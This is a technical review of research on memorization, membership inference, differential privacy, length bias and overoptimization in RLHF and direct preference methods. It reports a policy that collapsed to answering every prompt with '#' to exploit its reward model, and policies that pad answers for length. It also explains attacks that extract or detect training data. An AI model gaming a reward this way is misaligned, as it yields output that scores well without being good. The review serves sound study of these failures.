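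A model can complete code correctly without having memorized it. For instance, any competent model adds a closing bracket after "range(10". Pappu and colleagues therefore measure counterfactual memorization, in which an example counts as memorized if a model trained on it produces the target from the prompt but a control model trained without it does not.

The trained model's output must be within a normalized edit distance of 0.1 of the target, and the control model's must be more than 0.1 away. This distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into the other, divided by the length of the longer string, so a 50-character line can differ in up to five characters. Each model writes 64 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token, and the experimenters compare every stretch of the output that is as long as the target with the target itself.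 This detects copying even when a model keeps writing past the target, as models often do after reinforcement learning. In one example, the first line matched the target exactly, but the whole completion was at a distance of 0.82. The experimenters also excluded targets shorter than 10 tokens and targets that closely resembled something in the prompt.

### The central comparison

For the reinforcement learning test, Pappu and colleagues used Gemini Nano-1, a 1.8-billion-parameter model, as the policy and the much smaller T5-Base as the reward model. The policy had not seen the synthetic programs before. They trained the reward model on the labelled examples, then trained the policy on the same prompts without the targets. They used a variant of REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, rather than PPO. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of Gemini Nano-1 directly on the programs.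 They also trained two open models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, with IPO, the direct method that aims for a finite gap between chosen and rejected responses.

| Training | Ordinary code memorized | Personal file paths memorized |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning, Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning, Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

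On ordinary code, IPO memorized about as much as fine-tuning did. Reinforcement learning had a low memorization rate even though its reward model had learned its data. That reward model scored the good file-path examples clearly higher than the bad ones, whereas a reward model not trained on these examples scored both groups alike.

Pappu and colleagues conclude that reward-model reinforcement learning is the safer choice for sensitive preference data. In the October 2024 version of their paper, they even suggest including data collected from users in reward-model training.

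### Why IPO reproduced so few file paths

On file paths, IPO's results were much closer to those of reinforcement learning than to those of fine-tuning, even though IPO, like fine-tuning, trains on stored text. This does not fit a simple account in which direct methods memorize text and reinforcement learning does not. Fine-tuning shows that a model of this size could learn the paths. Each path appears in about 15 programs, and the fine-tuned model went through the data 18 times, so it was trained on each path around 270 times. The evidence for a privacy advantage is weakest for these paths, which are the part of the data that most resembles private information.

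IPO's finite target might explain this. With beta at 0.1, the loss reaches zero once the log ratio of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one by 5. If the rejected response's probability stays the same, the chosen one becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as likely. That would raise the probability of a line of ordinary code from 0.5 percent to 74 percent, but a path that started at one in a trillion would still be below one in a billion. Fine-tuning has no such limit. These numbers are only illustrative, because the paper gives few details of the IPO setup.

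The pairs may also have been hard to learn from. If the chosen and rejected responses differed only in the path, they were nearly identical. Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of similar responses can make the chosen one less likely, with both DPO and IPO.

The test may miss some leakage. As the paper describes it, a completion must match the path stored with that prompt. A model that put one of the 100 paths at random into every completion would match only about 1 percent of the time, even though every completion would reveal a stored path. IPO's 0.6 percent could therefore come from a model that often writes stored paths but has not learned which program each belongs to. The 0 percent for reinforcement learning is harder to explain this way.

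More generally, planted data may not resemble real user data. A real user's file path might appear once in a dataset, not 15 times. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of strings planted in fine-tuning data, lists as an open question which planted strings best represent the natural records an audit is meant to assess.

### The policy that printed only "#"

Pappu and colleagues also weakened the KL penalty to see whether the policy would reproduce more of the reward model's data. With beta at 0.005, the policy ended up answering every prompt with the single character "#".

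In Python, "#" begins a comment, a note that the computer ignores. Comments make up 40 to 50 percent of the lines in the ordinary programs, and every target taken from those programs had a good label. The experimenters think the reward model came to associate comments with high scores. A policy can then get a high score by printing "#", without reproducing anything that follows it in the data. If they are right, the policy learned a crude regularity of the dataset through the reward model, but not the dataset's text.

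To remove the link with comments, they trained another reward model on just the file-path examples, where only the personal paths had good labels. With beta still at 0.005, they ran reinforcement learning for 177 passes through the prompts and again found no clear case of memorization. This is plausible because the policy is rewarded for a stored path only if it writes that path, and it will almost certainly never write a path with a probability of one in a trillion during training. It is more likely to write something that shares a rewarded feature, such as "#", which is very easy to produce by chance.

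The paper's text reports the collapse at a beta of 0.005, but its table of benchmark results lists betas of 0.0005 and 0.25 for the same policy. At 0.0005, that policy scored 0.71 on filling in single missing lines, which a model that prints only "#" could not do. It is therefore unclear how strong the penalty was in the run that gave the 0.9 percent.

Two later studies support the broader reading. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the same data, leaving each preference pair out of the training data for five of them. They then compared how well the models trained on a pair ranked it with how well the other five did. The best predictors of memorization included details of how the datasets were made, such as which language model wrote a response or which recruitment wave an annotator belonged to. A reward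 model can thus memorize individual comparisons, but what it stores may be of little use for reconstructing a response.

Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, planted a preference in reinforcement learning data. They put a rare marker in some documents and rewarded answers to questions about those documents for containing an odd pattern, such as a short series of emoji. They then tried to tell policies trained with the documents from policies trained without them. A test's score is the probability that it ranks a policy trained with the documents above one trained without them, so 0.5 is chance. A test for the planted style scored 0.76, though only 1 percent of the training examples carried it. As with "#", reinforcement learning passed on a habit, though a weak one. Chen and colleagues argue that tests for memorized text do not work on such models, because reinforcement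 learning mainly changes style.

### Text memorized before and during reinforcement learning

A policy can also carry text it memorized during earlier fine-tuning into reinforcement learning. Pappu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano-1 on the synthetic programs, then ran reinforcement learning with a reward model that had not been trained on them. After fine-tuning, the model had memorized 319 of the ordinary examples. Between 43 and 47 percent of these remained memorized after reinforcement learning, and the strength of the KL penalty made little difference. Pappu and colleagues slightly overstate this result in their abstract, where they write that most such examples remain memorized.

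For the file paths, the penalty mattered much more:

| Stage | Personal file paths reproduced |
|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 54.8% |
| After reinforcement learning, beta 0.5 | 54.8% |
| After reinforcement learning, beta 0.1 | 46.8% |
| After reinforcement learning, beta 0.005 | 12.6% |

The weakest penalty also lowered the policy's score for filling in single lines of code from 0.51 to 0.22, so some of the apparent forgetting may be a general loss of skill. Developers could not rely on a weak penalty to remove private data that a model has already memorized.

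Reinforcement learning can even make such data easier to extract. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) took three models that had memorized some email addresses of employees at Enron, an American energy company whose emails are public. They then rewarded the models for answering factual questions unrelated to the emails, with no KL penalty. The share of 200 addresses that DeepSeek-V3.1 could produce, with several attempts at each, rose from 15.5 to 37 percent. The share rose from 0.5 to 5 percent for one Qwen model and from 5 to 13.5 percent for another. The smallest model never produced any of the invented addresses used as a check, which indicates real recall rather than better guessing. The figures come from the point in training where recall was highest, and the rewards came from a program that checked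 answers, not from a reward model. Still, they show that training that rewards recall can strengthen a model's memories even as it moves the model away from its starting point.

The trained policy could also leak the prompts used in reinforcement learning. Pappu and colleagues gave it 50 tokens of a prompt and checked whether it wrote the next 50. After 70 passes through the data, it did so for fewer than 0.5 percent of prompts, even at the lowest beta, where the penalty was weakest. A stronger penalty reduced this share further. In a separate test, a tenfold increase in the learning rate nearly doubled the share. With Gemini Pro, a larger model, the share stayed under 1 percent.

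*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that the risk is always this small. It studies Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with PPO on questions with checkable answers. When the experimenters supplied only the standard text that opens a conversation and let the model continue, some of its output repeated training questions word for word. Many training questions had also become more probable than under the base model, in some cases rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. This surprised the experimenters, because PPO rewards answers and does not aim to make the questions more likely, and they do not know what causes it.

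Barbero and colleagues also criticize measures that compare strings. In a separate test on fine-tuning data, they found at least ten times as many close matches when they compared texts by meaning as when they compared strings. A maths question with the same solution but different answer options got a string similarity of only 0.70. Pappu and colleagues require a similarity of at least 0.9, so they would not count it as memorized. Their rates measure near-verbatim copying and could miss a program that the model reproduced with different variable names.

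### Does the comparison isolate the training method?

The claim that direct methods memorize more rests on comparing IPO with reinforcement learning, but the runs also used different starting models and different kinds of control. Gemini Nano-1, used for reinforcement learning, had been trained on 14 billion tokens of public code and taught to fill gaps, while the Gemma models used for IPO were general-purpose. The control for reinforcement learning was a version of Gemini Nano-1 fine-tuned on other code, and the control for IPO was Gemma before any such tuning. A control that is worse at completing code will miss more of the predictable lines, and each line it misses can count as memorized by the trained model.

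Strictly, measuring counterfactual memorization requires a control model trained on everything except the example in question. Retraining a model for each example would take too much compute, so Pappu and colleagues used two controls trained on none of the synthetic programs. Those programs came from only about 160 task descriptions, or roughly 40 programs per task, so a model trained on them might complete a line correctly because its training data included dozens of similar programs. The controls had no such training, so the test can count learning the dataset's style as memorizing one example. This would inflate the rates for fine-tuning and IPO in particular, since both trained on the targets. Verhoeven and colleagues avoided the problem in their study of reward models by leaving out only part of the data each time.

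The data also differed in form, because the reward model trained on single examples labelled good or bad, while IPO needs pairs. The ordinary programs had no bad examples, and the paper gives little detail about where IPO's rejected responses came from. Which rejected responses are used can affect whether the chosen ones gain probability.

Training settings could also matter. The fine-tuned model in the persistence test memorized about 9 percent of the ordinary examples, half the rate of the fine-tuned model in the central comparison. But a twentyfold difference is harder to explain this way. The reinforcement learning result also has broader support than the comparison with IPO. Pappu and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning experiment with Gemini Pro and a larger reward model on the synthetic programs, a public code dataset and Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, and found little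 memorization each time. They tried IPO only on the synthetic programs.

Even if the difference is real, the comparison does not separate the effects of the reward model, the stored responses and the loss. The "#" run suggests that the source of the responses matters most, because the policy never trained on the stored targets. If so, online DPO should memorize little even without a reward model, and DPO on stored responses ranked by a reward model should memorize more, but Pappu and colleagues did not test either setup.

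The experiment did not include DPO either, and the IPO results may not apply to it. DPO lacks IPO's finite target, so it could make a chosen response more likely than IPO does, but likelihood displacement could instead reduce copying.

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison between IPO and reinforcement learning. The closest study on code, *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), compared fine-tuning with PPO from the same base models, using code tests as the reward for PPO. It changed programming tasks slightly so that the original solution no longer worked, then checked whether the models still gave that solution. PPO balanced solving the original tasks and adapting to the changed ones better than fine-tuning did. This is consistent with the gap between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the earlier experiment, but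 the study did not include a direct preference method, and a model can give the original solution to a changed task without having seen that solution in training.

Work on DPO shows that a direct method can also suppress stored text. Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, built pairs in which the rejected response revealed an invented private identifier and the chosen one did not. They trained Gemma 2 2B with DPO for 100 steps. The hidden part of an identifier had an average log probability of −31.9 per token in the model trained on the most pairs, far below the −7.3 in a model that never saw the identifiers. The study is small and did not test whether an attacker could still extract the identifiers. *ParaPO* (2025) applies the same idea to passages that a model memorized from its original training data, using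 DPO to make the model prefer a paraphrase of each passage to the passage itself. In Pappu and colleagues' data, the personal paths were always in the good examples, so their experiment does not show what a direct method does with private text that annotators reject.

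## Detecting whether a comparison was used in training

Membership inference means working out from a model's behavior whether a particular record was in its training data. The attacker already has the record, unlike someone trying to extract text from the model. A writer might check whether a company trained on their answers, or a stranger might confirm that someone's medical question is in a clinic's dataset.

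A model can reveal that a record was used in training even if it would never reproduce that record. If training raises a response's probability from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁶, the model will still practically never write it, but an attacker who can see the probabilities may notice that it has become 10,000 times as likely.

A membership test gives each record a score. The usual measure of its success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random record from the training data scores higher than a random record from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures the test's average performance, not how sure an attacker can be about any one record.

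### A test built from probability ratios

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, compared DPO and PPO with a test designed for preference data. For a single response, the test divides its probability under the policy by its probability under a reference model. A high ratio suggests a chosen response from the training data, and a low ratio suggests a rejected one. For a whole pair, the score is

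π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x) − π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)

If training made the "seven minutes" answer about the egg four times as likely and the vague answer half as likely, the score would be 3.5. If training barely changed the likelihood of either answer, both ratios would be near 1 and the score would be near 0.

The attacker needs token probabilities from both models, which is realistic mainly for models with public weights. But the reference model doesn't have to be an exact match. For a 3-billion-parameter policy, using a 7-billion-parameter reference from the same family lowered the AUROC for whole pairs only from 0.93 to 0.86.

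The experimenters used two datasets. The Stack Exchange data pairs answers to the same question, and the one with more votes is the chosen response. The IMDB data consists of film-review texts, and positive ones are the chosen responses. They fine-tuned each model on chosen responses, then trained one copy with DPO and another with a reward model and PPO. The table gives the AUROC for whole pairs.

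| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Open-LLaMA 3B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Open-LLaMA 7B | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

On Stack Exchange data, training pairs were easy to detect in every model trained with DPO but nearly undetectable in those trained with PPO. On IMDB data, there was almost no difference between the two methods for the larger models.

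Feng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks. With DPO, Mistral-7B could tell chosen from rejected IMDB responses with over 90 percent accuracy after a fifth of one pass through the training data. A model that learns a general rule this quickly treats unseen pairs much like the ones it trained on. DPO also makes only small updates for pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin, so later passes add little. Votes on a technical answer are harder to predict from its text, so the model has to learn more from each individual pair.

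The GPT-2 results fit this account, since the larger model was harder to attack on IMDB but not on Stack Exchange. The Open-LLaMA results fit less well, because tests on single IMDB responses reached about 0.6 after DPO, yet the pair score, which combines the two responses, was no better than guessing.

PPO's better privacy did not come with a lower reward. On Stack Exchange, Mistral-7B's average reward-model score was −1.95 after fine-tuning, −1.04 after DPO and −0.77 after PPO. If PPO was trained against this same reward model, the comparison is biased toward PPO.

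DPO's responses were more varied by one measure, the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number, which was 0.52 for DPO and 0.42 for PPO. But this ratio tends to fall as the amount of text grows. A measure based on 100-word segments gave almost equal values, 0.640 and 0.633.

### Does the theory predict the gap?

Feng and colleagues argue that DPO exposes its data because it overfits. They build on Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, who bound how far each method's policy falls short of the best possible reward on new prompts:

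shortfall with a reward model ≤ 2R + 2X

shortfall with DPO ≤ 2R + 2X + 2Y

R is the largest error in the learned reward, X is the error from having only a sample of prompts, and Y is the error from using stored responses instead of the policy's full range of responses. Each error counts twice because it can make the best policy look worse and the trained policy look better. Training against a reward model avoids Y because the policy can generate as many new responses as the compute budget allows.

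Feng and colleagues also give bounds for the training data, where DPO falls short by at most 2R and PPO by at most 2R + 2X. (Their proof gives 2Y instead of 2X.) DPO therefore has the lower bound on the training data and the higher bound on new data, which they interpret as overfitting.

The bounds cannot support that conclusion, because an upper bound only limits how large a shortfall can be. Suppose R is 0.1, X is 0.05 and Y is 0.2. The bounds on new prompts are then 0.3 for the reward-model method and 0.7 for DPO, but the real shortfalls could be 0.25 and 0.1. The bounds also use the same R for both methods, although a separate reward model and DPO's implicit reward can have different errors.

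Both analyses also set beta to zero, which makes DPO's implicit reward zero for every response. The DPO loss is then constant and can't train the model, so the analysis has to take the learned reward as given. In the experiments, beta was 0.4 for DPO, and PPO's penalty started at 0.1.

The inference from overfitting to detection is no better supported. Feng and colleagues prove a lower bound on a membership score, where a score of zero corresponds to a 50 percent chance that the record was in the training data. The bound is the logarithm of a probability minus a loss that cannot be negative, so it never exceeds zero and cannot guarantee that even the best attack beats guessing. Another of their results ranks DPO as more exposed than PPO, but it assumes that both methods reach their exact optimum and that the same loss threshold separates members from non-members for every record.

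Li and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, but their experiments suggest that DPO generalizes less well than training against a reward model in very small problems. In one experiment, they trained policies on 20 comparisons to choose among four actions. DPO fell 0.087 short of the best reward, and training against a reward model fell 0.069 short. When the policy used different input features from the reward model, the shortfalls were 0.49 for DPO and 0.28 for training against a reward model. They used no language models and did not test whether training comparisons could be detected, so the evidence for a privacy gap comes from the measurements by Feng's team.

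### How far the test favors DPO

The pair score is the difference that DPO trains the policy to widen, except that it leaves out the logarithms. PPO trains on new responses, so there is little reason to expect it to widen this difference on stored pairs in particular.

General-purpose tests give a fairer comparison, and Feng and colleagues ran six. These measure, for example, how predictable a text is to the model, or how much that changes when the text is put in lower case or slightly altered. On chosen Stack Exchange responses with one version of Mistral-7B, the six tests scored 0.54 to 0.60 after DPO and 0.51 to 0.53 after PPO, while the ratio test scored 0.80 after DPO and 0.52 after PPO. The gap between the methods was smaller on the general tests than on the ratio test for nearly every model on this dataset, and for GPT-2 the general tests sometimes showed slightly more exposure after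 PPO. On IMDB, no test of single responses separated the methods by more than 0.1 for the larger models.

An AUROC of 0.52 also shows only that this attack fails on the PPO policy. The experimenters did not attack the reward model, which was trained directly on the pairs. Since reward models can memorize individual comparisons, as Verhoeven and colleagues found, a developer who publishes a reward model might expose comparisons that the policy does not.

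The training settings also differed. DPO ran for three passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.0005, about nine times PPO's. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses for two passes at a learning rate of 0.00008 left those responses almost undetectable, with an AUROC of 0.53, so training on stored text is evidently not enough to make it recognizable by this test. Some of DPO's high score could come from its learning rate and number of passes.

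A later experiment makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. In their study of pairs that teach a model not to reveal private identifiers, Yang and colleagues adapted the ratio test to Gemma 2 2B. They averaged log probabilities over the tokens of each response, which prevents long responses from dominating the score. Their learning rate was a hundred times lower than in the earlier DPO runs, and training lasted only 100 steps. Even so, the test reached 0.80 on a model trained with ordinary helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. The members were pairs that the training program had drawn, and the non-members came from the same pool, so the two groups should be similar. They did not train a PPO model for comparison.

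Adding privacy pairs to the data appeared to help, since the overall AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.63. The results by type of pair are less encouraging:

| Privacy pairs added to 1,000 ordinary pairs | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.80 | not applicable |
| 269 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 538 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 1,076 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

With the most privacy pairs, the ordinary pairs were as easy to detect as before. The overall figure fell because the test now included privacy pairs, which it could not detect. These pairs may be so similar that training on some of them changes the model's response to all of them. In the middle rows, the ordinary pairs became harder to detect, but the number of training steps was fixed, so they also made up less of the training. Each figure averages three runs, with 17 to 55 members of each type per run.

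### Training with a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy limits every possible membership test, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Take any two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set E of possible trained models,

P(training on D gives a model in E) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in E) + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget, with a smaller budget giving stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If δ is zero, an attacker who starts with even odds can become at most 73 percent sure that a record was in the data when ε is 1, or 88 percent sure when ε is 2.

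Some methods protect only the label, which records which response the annotator preferred, and leave the prompt and both responses unprotected. The simplest flips each label at random with probability 1 / (1 + e^ε), which is 27 percent when ε is 1. Either training method can then use the randomized labels. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* shows that, for linear models, both methods reduce to the same kind of logistic regression on these labels. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that ordinary DPO has biased gradients when trained on them, and proposes a correction.

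Protecting the whole record usually requires DP-SGD, a private form of gradient descent that caps the size of each record's gradient and adds random noise to every update. *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies this to PPO. Because PPO makes several updates from each batch of responses, the method uses larger batches to keep the total number of updates close to that of ordinary training.

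Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, add noise only when training the reward model. Anything computed from a private model without using the data again is equally private, so the policy needs no noise of its own. DPO trains no separate reward model, so it must add noise to the policy's updates. Its gradients can also become very large when a response is improbable, and the cap on gradient size then distorts them. But the private reward model's guarantee no longer covers the whole process if developers reuse the private prompts for reinforcement learning or start from a policy fine-tuned on the private responses.

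Cho and Sun tested this on 32,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data with Gemma 2B. At ε = 1, their private reward model ranked 59.4 percent of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 51.9 percent for private DPO and 52.9 percent for a method that adds noise to both the reward model and the policy. The comparison puts DPO at a disadvantage. They scored its policy by the total log probability of each response rather than by its implicit reward, so the result also depends on the reference model's probabilities and the length of the response. They trained only a final linear layer for the reward model but many more weights for the policies. The method that adds noise to both also split the data in half and replaced PPO with a simpler update on stored pairs.

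Results were more mixed in their simulations, where they knew the true reward. With 1,000 comparisons and ε at 1, the private reward model and private DPO did about equally well when beta was 1. When beta was 2, the reward model did clearly better, with a shortfall of 0.02 compared with 0.27 for DPO. With only 100 comparisons and beta at 0.5, DPO did better.

In *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that DPO slightly outperformed PPO at equal privacy budgets (ε). With Llama 8B and ε = 3, a separate reward model gave the DPO policy an average score of 1.88 and the PPO policy 1.85. But the scores were higher at ε = 0, which should prevent any learning from the data, than at ε = 1. For a DeepSeek model, DPO led by almost exactly 0.025 at every budget and with every optimizer, which is implausibly regular for separate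 training runs with random noise.

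## Learning annotators' taste for long answers

Preference data also reflects habits that developers never meant to teach, and the best-measured of these is a preference for long answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three datasets in which the longer of two answers won 55.7, 59.6 and 63.1 percent of the comparisons. Although these preferences are modest, training on them with either DPO or reward-model reinforcement learning makes a model's answers much longer.

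Learning annotators' preference for long answers differs from memorizing a record such as a personal file path, which appears in a few examples and can be removed from the data by deleting them. The preference is spread over thousands of pairs, so deleting any one of them has almost no effect. Differential privacy would not remove it either, because it limits only the influence of single records. The preference is also a real pattern in the data. It is often reasonable, since a longer answer may be more complete, but it is a mistake to reward length for its own sake.

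### How a small tilt grows

Suppose a model can give only a short or a long answer to a prompt, and the reference model gives each half the time. Annotators pick the long one in 55.7 percent of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is log(0.557/0.443), or 0.23, and the best policy multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(0.23/β).

| Beta | Long answers under the best policy |
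|---|---|
| 1 | 55.7% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.04 | 99.7% |

With beta at 1, the policy gives each answer at the rate annotators preferred it. With the much lower values that developers normally use, it nearly always gives the answer that annotators preferred slightly more often. DPO and reward-model reinforcement learning have the same optimal policy, so both amplify the preference. Real answers can also keep getting longer, so a model that has learned to favor each extra word may write answers much longer than those in its data.

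A reward model can strengthen the bias toward long answers before policy training begins. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently their reward models ranked each training pair over five passes through the data. The models stayed near zero confidence on most pairs. When a model was confident, it usually favored the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the annotator had preferred the shorter one. Length is easy to detect, so a reward model can rely mostly on it when the other reasons for a preference are hard to learn.

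### How much of PPO's improvement was length

Singhal and colleagues trained Llama 7B with PPO on each of three preference datasets. WebGPT has human judgements of answers to open questions, Stack Exchange has pairs of answers ranked by votes, and RLCD has dialogues in which a language model deliberately wrote better and worse replies. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin.

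| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2 percent figure is less reliable because few WebGPT answers from before and after PPO had similar lengths. Tripling the KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and the share was then 15 percent. On Stack Exchange, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so PPO had less to gain by lengthening them.

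For the last row, the experimenters replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a chosen length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. This worked about as well as the learned reward. The judges were OpenAI models prompted to imitate human annotators, and they may also favor long answers. That can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT the policy trained on length alone won 56 percent of comparisons with answers averaging 118 tokens, while taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48 percent with an average of 141 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to add description to make its answers longer. If so, training for length improved the answers somewhat, and a higher win rate does not show that a reward model improved the policy in ways that rewarding length alone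 would not.

PPO does not lengthen answers by itself. The same team also trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, where a short refusal is often the most harmless reply. That model's scores fell slightly with length, and PPO did not lengthen the answers.

### Longer answers without a reward model

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found the same problem with DPO in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and on human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts. In the dialogue data, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. For the summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. These gaps are only 5 and 8 percent, but the DPO policies wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data, and lowering beta made them even longer.

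Their correction starts from the reinforcement learning objective and subtracts α times the number of tokens from the reward. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this reward gives the loss

−log σ( gap + α · (length of chosen − length of rejected) )

where "gap" is the usual difference between the implicit rewards. If the chosen answer is longer, the loss counts part of the preference as already explained by length, so the update is smaller. With α at 0.01 and a chosen answer 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the factor that scales the first update falls from 0.5 to 0.38. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the factor rises to 0.62.

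The corrected models wrote answers only slightly longer than the fine-tuned model's. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the chosen ones in the data, and at the same beta the correction made no significant difference to the win rate. The correction did raise the win rate when answers were equally long. Corrected models with a low beta wrote answers as long as those from ordinary DPO with a high beta, and their win rates were higher by close to 20 percent on dialogue and 15 percent on summaries.

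Learning to write longer answers also seems to keep a model from learning other preferences. On dialogue, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers in the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, although training ran for two passes. The corrected model improved throughout training, and ended with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long.

Park and colleagues trace the problem to how the implicit reward extrapolates. Length explained little of the variation in implicit reward for stored answers, but 30 to 46 percent for the policy's own answers. Part of this relationship follows from the definition of the implicit reward, which adds up log ratios over tokens. When the policy writes the text itself, the average log ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, so longer answers tend to collect a higher implicit reward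 even if the policy has no bias toward length. The length-corrected models also showed the relationship, which fits this explanation.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the DPO loss is sensitive to length, so the preference data is not the only cause of long outputs. Its modified loss reduces how much extra length affects each response's probability, which shortened outputs by 10 to 40 percent.

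### The same pairs in both methods

In an appendix, Singhal and colleagues also trained DPO on their three datasets. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens.

| Dataset | Before preference training | DPO | Reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 164 | 230 |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 248 | 257 |
| RLCD | 59 | 68 | 94 |

DPO lengthened the answers less on every dataset. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, describes DPO as especially prone to length bias because it lacks the smoothing effect of a separate reward model. But the appendix does not give DPO's beta or its other settings, and Park and colleagues found that beta alone can change the length considerably. Both methods learned the bias from the same pairs, but the figures are weak evidence about which learned more of it.

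A fair test would add a bias of known strength to the preference pairs, train both methods on them, and compare the policies at the same distance from the reference model. No published study appears to have done this for length or any other stylistic bias. Fisch and colleagues added length biases in their experiment but did not include PPO.

### When more training makes the answers worse

Length is one example of overoptimization, in which training keeps raising the measured reward while the true quality levels off or falls. Overoptimization is hard to study with human annotators because measuring the true quality of many thousands of answers would take a huge number of judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaced the annotators with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" score as the true quality.

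The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels and ran PPO against them without a KL penalty. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The labels contained no random errors or inconsistencies, so overoptimization can happen without careless annotators if the reward model learns their preferences imperfectly.

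The gold score followed the formula

gold score = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

Here KL is the policy's divergence from its starting point, and a and b are constants fitted to the runs. Quality peaks where the slope is zero, at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a were 0.6 and b were 0.3, quality would peak at a KL divergence of about 7. Lowering b to 0.2 would move the peak to about 55. Larger reward models had a lower b and about the same a, so a policy could train against them for longer before quality fell.

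The reward models also improved with more comparisons, but with fewer than about 2,000 they barely beat chance. One pass through four times as much data improved them, but four passes through the same data did no better than one. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit and doesn't train on new responses, so it might seem immune. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a direct method whose loss stops falling once the margin between the responses is large enough. They used seven values of beta and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

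| | Gao and colleagues | Rafailov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | PPO, or choosing the best of n answers | DPO, IPO, SLiC |
| Parameters | Reward models 3 million to 3 billion, policies 1.2 and 6 billion | Policies 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion |
| Measure of quality | Gold reward model | Win rate judged by GPT-4 |
| Peak | Later with larger reward models, at almost the same KL for both policy sizes | Often after a quarter of one pass when beta was low |

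Win rates rose and then fell with all three direct methods. The 1-billion-parameter model started to get worse almost immediately. IPO was less affected, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline, which is consistent with its finite target. Repeated training on the same examples cannot explain the decline, because quality could peak before the model had seen most of the pairs once.

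Rafailov and colleagues found that Gao's formula also fits the direct methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fits about equally well, so the match is weak evidence of a shared cause. The two sets of curves use different tasks and measures of quality, so they cannot show which method overoptimizes more. They do show that overoptimization still occurs without a reward model.

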